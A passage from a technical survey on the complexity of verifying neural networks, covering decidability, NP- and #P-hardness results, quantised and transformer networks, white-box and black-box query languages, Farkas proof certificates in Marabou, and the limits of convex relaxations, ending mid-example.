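Isac and colleagues prove that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1) activations is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. Reducing verification to Tarski's problem is straightforward because the activations can be expressed in Tarski's language. For example, a sigmoid unit y = σ(x) becomes (e^x + 1)·y = e^x.

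The other direction requires building the logarithm, and from it multiplication, out of activation functions. A query can express the inverse of an activation function, for example by requiring a value whose sigmoid is x. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse sigmoid of x, minus twice the inverse tanh of x, plus NLReLU(x), equals ln(x). At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which sum to −0.693, or ln(0.5). Multiplication of positive numbers follows because ln(a·b) = ln(a) + ln(b).

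The theorem's proof relies on NLReLU, which hardly anyone uses, and Isac and colleagues did not know how to do without it. So the theorem doesn't establish that verifying networks with only sigmoid and ReLU units is as hard as Tarski's problem. Isac and colleagues also mention an earlier proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

The other reason is that the open problem mostly concerns cases where the largest output exactly equals the claimed bound. On a closed box of inputs, a program can compute a sigmoid network's largest output to any desired accuracy. If the claim is y ≤ 1 and the largest output is 0.93, the program eventually proves the claim. If the largest output is 1.07, it eventually finds a counterexample. It may run forever only if the largest output is exactly 1. Allowing an error tolerance removes this case, and Isac and colleagues cite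 a proof that reachability with a tolerance is NP-complete for activation functions such as ReLU and sigmoid.

Hankala and colleagues show that training is undecidable for networks with sine-like activations, so no algorithm can solve it in general. A sine has infinitely many evenly spaced zeros, which formulas can use to pick out the whole numbers, and it is undecidable whether equations over the whole numbers have solutions.

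### Fixed precision

Deployed networks compute with a fixed number of bits, so they have finitely many possible inputs and every claim about them is decidable. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that reachability with linear constraints is NP-complete for a network whose weights are already in the fixed-bit format, as it is over the real numbers. Membership in NP is simpler to prove with fixed-bit arithmetic, because an input has few bits and can itself serve as the certificate.

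Bit-vector specifications can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs, for example to claim that the last bit is always zero. Checking them is also NP-complete for a network already in its fixed format.

The complexity rises in a less familiar setting, where the query contains exact rational weights and a description of the number format. This description can be much shorter than the numbers it describes. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write, but a single input then has a million bits, so it is no longer a short certificate. With bit-vector specifications, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a constant width.

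Alsmann and colleagues prove the upper bound with an automaton that reads all the numbers in parallel, one bit position at a time. It stores the carries from the additions but never a number in full. This fails for general floating-point numbers, because adding two of them means shifting one by the difference of their exponents, and the automaton would have to store all the bits in between. The problem for these numbers is known to be PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME, which allows exponentially long certificates.

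Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE-hardness in 2021, and many people took their result to show that quantisation makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the richer specifications instead. Their own results suggest that richer specifications are not enough on their own, since bit-vector specifications cause no increase when the network is already in its fixed format. In practice, formats have 8, 16 or 32 bits, so the NP results are the relevant ones.

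They conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with tools for real numbers. This is too optimistic, because two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time. For networks without ReLU units, queries over the real numbers are linear programs and take polynomial time. If the inputs have to lie on a grid, the same queries become integer programs, which are NP-complete.

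### Transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, alternates feed-forward layers with attention. Attention multiplies activations with one another to compute scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing e^x for each score x by the sum of these exponentials over all scores. Attention uses the weights to average other activations.

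The results above give some bounds for transformers on inputs of a fixed length. The feed-forward part of a single transformer block has one hidden layer, often of ReLU units, which is enough for the 3SAT construction. Reachability is therefore NP-hard even when attention contributes nothing and there is no normalisation. Tarski's language can express softmax, the products in attention and the square roots in normalisation, so a positive answer to his problem would make exact claims about such transformers decidable. Attention can also imitate a sigmoid unit, because when the two scores are x and 0, the first weight is σ(x).

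Language models read tokens from a finite vocabulary and run in fixed precision, so one could in principle try every input of a fixed length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100, there are about 10^470 inputs.

If the input can have any length, even this method cannot be used. Bollig shows that it is undecidable whether a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, accepts at least one sequence. Isac and colleagues cite a similar result for certain graph neural networks, whose inputs are graphs of any size. Neither proof applies directly to transformers, but both show that a claim about inputs of every length can be much harder to decide than the same claim about inputs of length 100.

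### Counting and probability

Suppose that x1 and x2 in the running example are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that y is at least 1/2 is then the area of the part of the unit square where |x1 − x2| ≥ 1/2. This part consists of two triangles in opposite corners, each with two sides of length 1/2 and an area of 1/8, so P(y ≥ 1/2) = 1/4.

One input, such as (0.5, 0), shows that y can reach 1/2. Proving that the probability is exactly 1/4 requires finding all the regions where y ≥ 1/2 and adding up their volumes. Each on/off pattern can contribute its own region, so a network with k ReLU units may have up to 2^k regions. In high dimensions, computing even one volume may be hard.

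A variation on the 3SAT construction shows that computing exact probabilities is #P-hard. Take a formula with n variables and give the network n independent uniform inputs. Two ReLU units per input can form a steep ramp that outputs 0 below one half and 1 above it, except in an interval of width 1/K around one half, so each input acts as a fair coin. Further ReLU units evaluate the clauses, and the output y is 1 if all of them are true and 0 if any is false. If the ramps were perfect steps, P(y ≥ 1/2) would be the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. With K = n·2^(n+2), the intervals change this probability by at most a quarter of 2^−n, so multiplying it by 2^n and rounding to the nearest integer still gives the number of satisfying assignments. K is enormous but takes only slightly more than n bits to write down. Computing the probability exactly is therefore at least as hard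 as counting satisfying assignments, the standard #P-complete problem.

In this construction, the average of y is equally close to the same fraction, so computing exact averages is #P-hard too. This affects mean ablation, which replaces a unit's value with its average. Running the network on every example gives the exact average over a finite list, but the exact average over a continuous distribution may be infeasible to compute.

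About 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however large the network. But such an estimate is not a proof, and it can't distinguish an event of probability zero from a very rare one.

### Languages with interventions

Ablation and patching are interventions, in which someone sets part of a system to a chosen value and observes the effect. Formal languages for interventions come from the study of causality. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard proved that these languages are not much harder to reason in than languages that only describe probabilities. Schaefer and colleagues include this result in their survey.

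In a probabilistic language, formulas relate polynomials in probabilities, as in P(A and B) = P(A)·P(B). A causal language can also mention the probability that B would hold if someone made A true. The satisfiability problem for each language is to decide whether any model makes a given formula true. Both problems are ∃ℝ-complete, so adding interventions does not raise the complexity class. Roughly, this is because a causal model with random background conditions is a probability distribution over deterministic mechanisms. Each mechanism either has or lacks the property "B would hold if someone made A true", so the probability of that property is an ordinary probability.

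Adding compact notation to the language makes claims harder to decide than adding interventions does. Schaefer and colleagues report that allowing a summation sign, which can abbreviate exponentially long sums, raises the complexity to succ-∃ℝ, the version of ∃ℝ for formulas given only by a compact description.

The result of Mossé, Ibeling and Icard is about deciding whether any model satisfies a formula. Verifying a network, by contrast, means checking whether a claim is true of one particular model whose weights are all known. Satisfiability results don't imply that this is easy or that it is hard. For a ReLU network and a fixed set of interventions, the better reason for optimism, given earlier, is that an edited copy is another network.

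### What hardness implies for trained networks

The table lists the exact problem for each result, because small differences in the problem can change the answer.

| Construct | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear constraints on inputs and outputs | Does some input of a ReLU network satisfy them? | NP-complete, even with one hidden layer |
| Universal claims | Do all inputs satisfy them? | coNP-complete |
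| "Or", "not", hidden values, a fixed number of copies | Does some input satisfy the constraints? | NP-complete |
| Nested quantifiers | Is the claim true of a ReLU network? | Decidable; PSPACE-hard if nesting is unlimited |
| Products of variables, or squaring units | Does some input satisfy the constraints? | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units | Does some input satisfy the constraints exactly? | Decidable exactly if Tarski's problem is |
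| Fixed-precision weights | Does some input satisfy linear or bit-vector constraints? | NP-complete |
| Number format given in the query | Does some input satisfy bit-vector constraints? | PSPACE-complete for fixed point; PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME for general floating point |
| Softmax attention, fixed input length | Does some real-valued input satisfy the constraints? | NP-hard; decidable if Tarski's problem is |
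| Probabilities and averages | What is the exact value for a ReLU network? | #P-hard |
| Probabilities, with or without interventions | Does any model satisfy the formula? | ∃ℝ-complete |

NP-hardness means that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm is fast on every network. The networks in the proof encode logical formulas, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. On the ACAS Xu networks, the leading verifiers do far less work than the worst case requires, because bounds let them skip many case splits. If the bounds leave k units undecided, there are at most 2^k cases, so k predicts the difficulty better than the size of the network does.

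A problem's place in the table does not determine how long a particular claim will take to check. A claim about a ReLU network that barely holds may need millions of case splits, while a claim about a sigmoid network that holds by a wide margin may need only one round of bounds, even though the ReLU problem is in a lower complexity class.

Sälzer and Lange's hardness proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and networks with three distinct weights, so neither of these simple restrictions guarantees fast verification. Hardness also matters when a network's supplier has an interest in the result. The supplier can choose the weights and could deliberately build a hard formula into the network, so an inspector can't assume it will be as easy to verify as one produced by ordinary training.

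## Should the language see the weights or only the function they compute?

A black-box language can refer only to the function a network computes, while a white-box language can also refer to its units, connections and weights. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) compares one language of each kind. The paper uses "query" in the sense of database theory, where it means any question about stored data, so a query can be any question about a network, including one whose answer is a number.

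### The two languages

The black-box language is first-order logic over the real numbers. Its variables stand for numbers. Its formulas use addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", quantifiers nested to any depth, and a symbol F for the network's function. The linear fragment allows multiplication only by fixed numbers. The output bound from the running example is a linear formula:

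∀x1 ∀x2 (0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 → F(x1, x2) ≤ 1)

Bollig's logic is also of this kind. Nested quantifiers let a user ask for a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to an input that would have changed the outcome. On a = (0.8, 0.3), the running example gives 0.5. The nearest input x with an output of at least 0.9 satisfies

F(x) ≥ 0.9 and ∀y (F(y) ≥ 0.9 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a))

If the distance d is the larger of the changes to the two inputs, the answer is (1, 0.1). (Grohe and colleagues write "> 0.9", but then no input satisfies the formula, because there is always a slightly closer one with an output above 0.9.)

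The white-box language is FO(SUM), first-order logic with summation. It treats the network as a graph, much like a database with one table of units and their biases and another of connections and their weights. Variables range over units. Formulas can mention the bias b(u) and the weight w(u, v), do arithmetic with them, and sum over all units that meet a condition. Here is the output of the running example on an input (a1, a2):

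- value(u) = ReLU(b(u) + w(in1, u)·a1 + w(in2, u)·a2)
- output = b(out) + the sum of w(u, out)·value(u) over all units u connected to out

The user can find units that hardly matter on this input by writing a second version of the output that sums over every unit except z, and requiring the two versions to differ by less than some ε. This formula expresses ablating z to zero. With ε = 0.1 and the input (0.8, 0.3), h2 meets the condition but h1 does not, since removing h1 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. The claim that some three units are enough on this input can also be written as a single formula, with three quantifiers over units, whereas checking it in VNN-LIB would take millions of queries.

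Data complexity measures how the computation needed to evaluate a fixed query grows with the size of the network. The complexity results in the previous section also counted the length of the claim. FO(SUM) has polynomial-time data complexity because a program can try every combination of units for the query's variables, which means 27 million combinations for three variables and 300 units. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) gives a sharper bound, which implies that computers can evaluate these queries with a high degree of parallelism.

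### Why neither language covers the other

FO(SUM) can express "the network has at most ten weights", but the black-box language cannot, because the number of weights is not a property of the function the network computes.

A fairer comparison covers only model-agnostic queries, which have the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function on all real inputs. Counting weights is not model-agnostic. If we take the example network with units h1 and h2 and replace h1 with two copies of itself, each connected to the output with weight 1/2, the function stays the same everywhere, but the number of weights, including biases, rises from 9 to 13. Comparing the original network with the one with units g1 and g2 would not show this, because the two agree only on the unit square (on (2, 0) they give 2 and 3).

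Even among model-agnostic queries, each language can express some that the other cannot. For example, FO(SUM) can express whether a one-input network with one hidden layer computes a function whose integral from 0 to 1 is zero, but Grohe and colleagues prove that the black-box language cannot. They take two finite sets of numbers and build a function with an upward tooth at each number in the first and a downward tooth of the same size at each number in the second. The integral is zero exactly when the sets are equally large, and earlier work had shown that first-order logic over the reals cannot compare the sizes of finite sets.

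In the other direction, F(0) = 0 is a trivial black-box formula, but no single FO(SUM) formula expresses it for networks of every depth. Computing the output takes one nested sum per layer, so any given formula works only up to a fixed depth. Any FO(SUM) formula that is model-agnostic on networks of every depth is either true of all of them or false of all of them.

The proof relies on the fact that a formula without recursion can only relate units that are a limited number of connections apart. It uses a network with two long chains of units, where a small network A sits in the middle of the first chain, a different small network B sits in the middle of the second, and only the first chain affects the output. Swapping A and B changes the function. But if the chains are long enough, a given formula has the same truth value before and after the swap, because A and B have the same surroundings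 within the distance the formula can cover.

### From real numbers to cells

The 2024 paper's main theorem is that FO(SUM) can express every linear black-box query when the numbers of layers and inputs are fixed. Grohe and colleagues paraphrase it as "SQL can verify neural networks". This is surprising because black-box formulas quantify over infinitely many numbers, while FO(SUM) formulas quantify only over a finite set of units.

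The proof relies on the network's function being piecewise linear. Fix x2 at 1/2 in the running example, so that F(x) = |x − 1/2|, and take the claim that every t from 0 to 1/2 is the output for some x. In a plane with t on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis, draw these lines:

- x = 1/2, where F has its kink
- x = 1/2 + t and x = 1/2 − t, where F(x) = t for t ≥ 0
- t = 0 and t = 1/2, which come from the claim

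The lines cut the plane into cells, including pieces of the lines and the points where they cross. Within one cell, each part of the claim is either true everywhere or false everywhere. The cells form stacks, one above each piece of the t-axis. For any t in a piece, some x satisfies F(x) = t exactly when at least one cell in the stack above that piece satisfies the equation. There is such a cell above t = 0, above the interval between 0 and 1/2, and above t = 1/2, so the claim is true.

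The general proof constructs the pieces of F layer by layer and adds the boundaries that come from the claim. Each boundary can be computed from the weights, so a few units are enough to identify a cell in a formula, and quantifiers over numbers can be replaced with quantifiers over cells.

The same idea lets FO(SUM) express integrals. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each hidden unit u may have a kink at −b(u)/w(in, u). The function is straight between neighbouring kinks, so its integral is a sum of areas of trapezoids. For |x − 1/2|, both hidden units have their kink at 1/2. Summing over units would count each area twice and give 1/2, so the formula divides by the number of duplicates and gets the correct 1/4. With more inputs or layers, the formula uses the cell decomposition. FO(SUM) can therefore express the average output over a box of inputs, which VNN-LIB cannot.

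The theorem may be hard to use in practice because the number of cells can be very large. It is polynomial in the number of units, but the exponent grows with the numbers of inputs and layers. One hidden layer of 300 units divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 45,151 regions. With five inputs, the maximum is about 20 billion, and with the 784 inputs of a small image, all 2^300 on/off patterns can occur. The translated queries are also complicated, and Grohe and colleagues leave open whether white-box querying can be made practical.

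Grohe calls one consequence remarkable. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, deciding whether a network ever gives a non-zero output takes only polynomial time, whereas the similar problem for Boolean circuits is already hard at depth three. But the hard circuit problem allows any number of inputs. Without a limit on inputs, the network problem is NP-hard too, even with only two hidden layers. In the 3SAT example with three variables, a second layer with the single unit ReLU(y − 1) gives a non-zero output for some inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. (Two more first-layer units per input, which lower y outside that range, extend this to all real inputs.)

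### Recursion for networks of any depth

*Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) adds recursion to FO(SUM) to remove the limit on layers. In the resulting language, IFP(SUM), a rule can define a number for each unit in terms of the numbers at other units. All the numbers start undefined. The evaluator applies the rule repeatedly, filling in only undefined values, until nothing changes.

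A single rule now evaluates networks of any depth. An input unit takes the given value. A hidden unit takes the ReLU of its bias plus the weighted sum of the values feeding into it, and the output unit does the same without the ReLU. For the input (0.8, 0.3), the first round of applying the rule sets the two input units, the second gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, and the third gives the output, 0.5.

Recursion can also produce enormous numbers. If a rule squares the previous value at each unit along a chain, the number of digits grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The scalar fragment of IFP(SUM) prevents this by forbidding the multiplication of two recursively defined values and division by such a value. It still allows multiplication by a weight, so it includes the evaluation rule, and its data complexity is polynomial. (It excludes the products in transformer attention, so the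 same kind of rule would not evaluate a transformer.)

Which model-agnostic queries the scalar fragment can express depends on the reduced network, which merges duplicate units. The grouping starts from the inputs and works forward. Two hidden units at the same depth are duplicates if they have the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each earlier group of duplicates. The reduced network replaces each group with one unit and sums the group's outgoing weights. In the network with two copies of h1, the copies merge and their outgoing weights add up to 1, which restores the running example.

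Grohe and colleagues prove that the scalar fragment can express every model-agnostic query that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer, provided the reduced networks have polynomially bounded weights. This means each weight is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most a fixed polynomial in the number of units. The proof orders the units of the reduced network, then applies a classical theorem about logics with recursion.

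The condition on weights is necessary. If an input connects to the output through *a* identical hidden units and every connection weight is 1, then f(1) = *a*. Whether f(1) is even is easy to compute, but IFP(SUM) cannot express it, even without the scalar restriction. The hidden units are interchangeable, so a formula can do little more than compare their number with fixed bounds. The original weights are all small, but the reduced network has a single hidden unit with an outgoing weight of *a*.

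Deciding whether f(x) ≠ 0 for some x is a very simple model-agnostic query, but it is NP-complete even for networks with one input and one output. The proof reduces from 3SAT, as before, but encodes the truth values of all n variables as the binary digits of one number between 0 and 1. A deep network can recover these digits one after another, so limiting the number of inputs doesn't help unless the number of layers is limited too. The scalar fragment cannot express this query unless P equals NP. Grohe and colleagues conjecture that even full IFP(SUM) cannot express all linear black-box queries.

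This result also limits the 2024 paper's remark that black-box queries on ReLU networks take polynomial time in principle. The remark is true if the function is given as a list of its linear pieces, but deep networks can have far more pieces than units. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Composing 30 copies of it takes 60 hidden units and produces over a billion pieces.

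### What this means for claims about mechanisms

Statements about a network's wiring can often be checked with little computation, but they may be true of one network and false of another that computes the same function. Statements about behaviour avoid this problem because they depend only on the function, though checking them can take a great deal of computation. Many interpretability claims mix the two by naming a unit and then describing what it does on all inputs. The table separates these cases for ReLU networks.

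| Claim | Cost as the network grows | Same answer for every network with the same function? |
|---|---|---|
| The network has at most ten weights | Polynomial | No |
| Removing unit z changes the output by less than ε on this input | Polynomial | No |
| Removing unit z changes the output by less than ε on all inputs | coNP-complete; polynomial for fixed numbers of inputs and layers | No |
| The output is at most 1 on this input | Polynomial | Yes |
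| The output is at most 1 on all inputs | coNP-complete; polynomial for fixed numbers of inputs and layers | Yes |

So a claim is hard to check because it covers all inputs, whether or not it mentions a unit. Still, facts about weights that are easy to check sometimes settle a claim about all inputs. For example, two units with opposite weights and no biases can never both be active.

A claim about a mechanism should be able to be true of one network and false of another that computes the same function, because it describes how a particular network computes that function. But some of these differences are misleading. Suppose we replace h1 with 100 copies, each with an outgoing weight of 1/100. Removing any one copy changes the output by at most 0.01 on the unit square, so a test with ε = 0.02 classifies every copy as unimportant, even though removing all of them changes the output as much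 as removing the original h1 would. Merging duplicate units before the test would solve this particular problem.

Reducing the network wouldn't help with rescaling. If someone doubles the weights into h1 and halves the weight out of it, the mechanism is the same in any useful sense, but "the weight from x1 to h1 is 1" becomes false, and the reduced network changes too. No polynomial-time procedure can turn all networks for the same function into one standard network unless P equals NP, because comparing the results would decide whether two networks compute the same function. People who write white-box claims therefore have to decide which changes should leave a claim true and word it accordingly. The product of the weight from x1 to h1 and the weight out of h1 is still 1 after rescaling, so a claim about that product is safer than a claim about either weight.

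## What does a checkable proof look like, and which true claims do cheap proofs miss?

A counterexample to a claim about an ACAS Xu network consists of five numbers, one for each input. A proof that there is no counterexample is usually much longer. In 2022, Isac and colleagues had the verifier Marabou produce proofs for 113 UNSAT queries about these networks, and the proofs averaged about 13,000 leaves. That is far below the worst case of 2^300, but unless NP equals coNP, no method can keep all such proofs to polynomial length.

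Some claims about infinitely many inputs have very short proofs. A proof can be shorter when it can leave out more of the network's behaviour.

### Three attempts on the running example

In the running example, z = x1 − x2, h1 = ReLU(z), h2 = ReLU(−z) and y = h1 + h2, with both inputs between 0 and 1.

Interval bounds take the least computation. They record only a lower and an upper limit for each value. Here z lies between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is true but loose, since the largest output is 1. Interval bounds cannot prove y ≤ 1 because they allow h1 and h2 to be 1 at the same time, although h1 is 1 only when z = 1 and h2 is 1 only when z = −1.

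A linear relaxation bounds h1 and h2 in terms of z. The graph of h1 against z runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). The smallest convex set containing this graph is the triangle with those three corners, whose edges give the inequalities h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z and h1 ≤ (z + 1)/2. The triangle is a relaxation of the unit because it contains every pair (z, h1) that the unit can produce, and some that it cannot. The same construction for h2 gives h2 ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two upper bounds gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without a case split.

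The claim that h1 and h2 are never both at least 1/4 is true, because one of them is always zero. But the point z = 0, h1 = h2 = 1/2 satisfies all the inequalities of both triangles, so no proof that uses only those inequalities can establish the claim. The strongest claim of this form that follows from them is that h1 and h2 are never both above 1/2.

A case split on h1 settles it:

- If h1 is off, then h1 = 0, which contradicts h1 ≥ 1/4.
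- If h1 is on, then z ≥ 0. The input of h2 is −z, which is at most 0, so h2 = 0. This contradicts h2 ≥ 1/4.

(Both cases include z = 0. This is harmless, because the cases only have to cover every input.)

### Farkas certificates

The proof of y ≤ 1 consisted of adding two inequalities. A Farkas certificate generalizes this to a list of multipliers that combine linear constraints into a contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist exactly when the constraints have no solution.

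Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, defines the certificate by three tests. If the constraints are A·v ≤ b, then

- no multiplier is negative,
- the weighted sum of the left-hand sides is zero, because all the variables cancel, and
- the weighted sum of the right-hand sides is negative.

Together these give "0 ≤ a negative number". For example, suppose a query about the running example asks whether y can reach 1.01. The relevant constraints are

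- h1 − z/2 ≤ 1/2
- h2 + z/2 ≤ 1/2
- −h1 − h2 ≤ −1.01

With the multipliers 1, 1 and 1, they add up to 0 ≤ −0.01, so the answer is UNSAT.

The negation of the claim y ≤ 1 is y > 1, a strict inequality, which the format cannot express. Gokavarapu therefore also defines entailment certificates, in which the weighted sum of the constraints is the claim to be proved. Here, the multipliers 1 and 1 on the first two constraints give h1 + h2 ≤ 1. Such a certificate exists whenever a linear inequality follows from satisfiable linear constraints, and it can have rational coefficients if all the constraints do. So when a relaxation fails to prove a true linear bound, the cause is information lost in the relaxation, not the certificate format.

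A program checks a certificate by multiplying the rows by their multipliers, adding them up and testing some signs. The number of operations is proportional to the number of nonzero entries in those rows. Finding the multipliers is harder because it requires solving a linear program.

Isac and colleagues' 2025 proof-minimisation experiments roughly fit this. Before minimisation, a proof vector took about 150 times as long to check on the digit classifier in CORA as on ACAS Xu. The digit classifier has about 44 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network (about 573,500 against 13,000). The rest of the difference may come from its proof vectors having fewer zeros.

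Gokavarapu proves that every unsatisfiable system in d variables has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, no matter how many constraints the verifier has added. An ACAS Xu network has 610 variables, counting one for each input and output and two for each hidden unit, so 611 nonzero multipliers are enough for a leaf. This limits the size of each leaf's certificate, but not the number of leaves.

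### Proof trees

A single certificate can refute only a system of linear constraints. If a proof needs case splits, each leaf of the tree of cases gets its own certificate.

Marabou uses a slightly different form of Farkas' lemma, in which the constraints are equations, A·v = 0, and every variable has a lower and an upper bound. The multipliers can be positive or negative, because multiplying an equation by a negative number leaves it true. For any solution, the weighted sum of the equations' left-hand sides must equal 0. The checker uses the bounds to compute the largest value this sum could take, and accepts the leaf if that value is below 0.

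Here is a proof tree in this style for the claim that h1 and h2 are never both at least 1/4:

1. The root holds the query, including the bounds h1 ≥ 1/4 and h2 ≥ 1/4, and a split on h1.
2. In the branch where h1 is off, its upper bound is 0 and its lower bound is 1/4. The leaf only has to name h1 as the variable with contradictory bounds.
3. In the branch where h1 is on, z ≥ 0. A lemma records that h2 is at most 0. Its proof is a multiplier for the equation that defines the input of h2 as −z, plus the name of the rule "if a ReLU unit's input is at most 0, so is its output".
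4. The leaf below the lemma names h2, whose bounds now contradict each other.

Marabou needs lemmas because no linear combination of equations can justify a step that depends on how ReLU behaves. The checker allows only a fixed list of rules for such steps.

Marabou records less for bounds that follow from the equations alone. One run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and many of the new bounds are not used in the final contradiction. So it keeps only two vectors for each variable, one that justifies its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, and updates them as the bounds improve.

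The checker walks through the tree and confirms that the root matches the query, that the two branches below each split are the on and off cases of a ReLU in the network, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that each leaf gives a contradiction. It doesn't need to search for splits or solve linear programs.

### What convex relaxations cannot prove

Verifiers tend to use relaxations rather than case splits, but relaxations miss some true claims. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) distinguishes interval bounds, single-neuron relaxations such as the triangle, and multi-neuron relaxations, which use the smallest convex set around the joint behaviour of several units in a layer.

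For the running example, the joint relaxation of h1 and h2 is easy to compute. The possible values of (z, h1, h2) form two line segments, one from (−1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0) and one from there to (1, 1, 0), so the smallest convex set containing them is the flat triangle with these three corners. This triangle lies in the plane h1 − h2 = z. The equation is true of the network, but the separate triangles for h1 and h2 don't imply it, because they allow z = 0, h1 = 1/2 and h2 = 0.

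| True claim | Interval bounds | Separate triangles | Joint relaxation | Case split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2 | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| y ≤ 1 | Missed | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| h1 − h2 = x1 − x2 | Missed | Missed | Proved | Proved |
| h1 and h2 are never both at least 1/4 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Proved |

The triangle is the smallest convex set around one ReLU unit, so no other method that uses a convex set for each unit separately can prove more. This limit is known as the single-neuron convex barrier, and *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* credits it to Salman and colleagues (2019).

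The last row of the table is a problem for every convex relaxation. The input (1, 0) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and the input (0, 1) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. A convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, where h1 = h2 = 1/2.

The same difficulty affects plain output bounds in deeper networks. Suppose a second layer computes the smaller of h1 and h2, as h2 − ReLU(h2 − h1), and its output is 0 on every input. If a verifier replaces the first layer with a convex set before it analyses the second, that set contains h1 = h2 = 1/2, so the verifier cannot prove an upper bound below 1/2. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that multi-neuron relaxations face a general limit of this sort, a "universal convex barrier", and remain incomplete however much computation they use.

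They can become complete if the verifier also divides the domain into convex pieces or rewrites the network as an equivalent one. In the running example, cutting the square along x1 = x2 makes both units linear on each half, so no relaxation is needed. This is the same as the case split on h1. In a large network, though, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and so can the work of checking them, as is usual for complete methods.

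How a network is written also affects which proofs that need little computation succeed. The network with units g1 and g2 computes the same function on the square as the one with h1 and h2. Interval bounds put the output of the h-network between 0 and 2, which proves y ≥ 0, but they only put the output of the g-network between −1 and 3, which is too loose to prove it.

This affects which claims about mechanisms have short proofs. The claim that two units are never active together excludes a combination of values that lies between permitted ones, as in the last row of the table. Proving such claims tends to require case splits. Bounds on a weighted sum of units are more likely to have short proofs.

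### How well proof production works in Marabou

In the 2022 experiments, writing proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original query. For 97 of the 113 UNSAT queries, every leaf passed the check. Most of the others had only a few faulty leaves. Isac and colleagues propose passing such leaves to an SMT solver, a general-purpose logic solver that typically uses sound arithmetic. The solver they used, cvc5, took less than 20 seconds for each faulty leaf. SMT solvers are very slow on whole networks, but the verifier has already done most of the work by the time it reaches a leaf.

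The 5.7% understates the full overhead because a user who wants proofs also loses some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds. Isac and colleagues had not yet added proof support to these methods, so they switched them off. Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search, stayed on but produced no proofs, so the certificates do not cover errors made there.

Cordeiro and colleagues list Marabou as the only one of the neural network verifiers they compare that produces certificates. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, relies on abstract interpretation, which propagates bounds through the network. Marabou's proofs do not yet cover such methods. Isac and colleagues call adding them "inherently more complex", because each linear relaxation would need its own proof. For now, users often have to choose between the fastest verifiers and one whose answers they can check. At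 VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries. In 2025, the proof-producing version of Marabou settled 151 of 180 at best, with five hours and 16 gigabytes for each query. The hardware and time limits differed, so this comparison is rough.

Another approach is to prove in advance that a verifier's rules are sound, so that individual runs need no certificates. Isac and colleagues mention work by Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) that turns this into a query for an SMT solver. This approach avoids storing a proof for each run, but it doesn't rule out rounding errors in a particular run.

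### Proving the checker correct

Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could accept a faulty proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a new checker written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and the proofs about the checker apply to the same program that runs.

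They proved in Imandra that if the multipliers pass the test, the linear constraints have no solution. This is the direction of Farkas' lemma required for soundness. The other direction, that every unsatisfiable system has such multipliers, matters for completeness. They also proved that if the linear constraints have no solution, the full query, which adds the ReLU constraints, has none either.

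These results cover only the core of the checker. A tree can have valid certificates at every leaf and still prove nothing if it leaves out a branch. For instance, a tree with only the branch where h1 is on could "prove" that x1 is never smaller than x2. The checker tests that each split has both branches and that each lemma follows a permitted rule, but in 2024 the code for these tests had no complete proof of correctness. Desmartin and colleagues proved several of the necessary facts and left full certification to future work.

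Exact arithmetic makes the checker slower. An earlier paper on the project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes several checking modes that trade reliability against speed. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest implementing the same algorithm in several languages, so that users can choose.

An exact checker doesn't need exact multipliers if the proof format tolerates small errors. Suppose the verifier computes 0.999 instead of 1 for the second multiplier in the certificate against y ≥ 1.01. The variables no longer cancel, and the weighted sum becomes

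−0.001·h2 − 0.0005·z ≤ −0.0105

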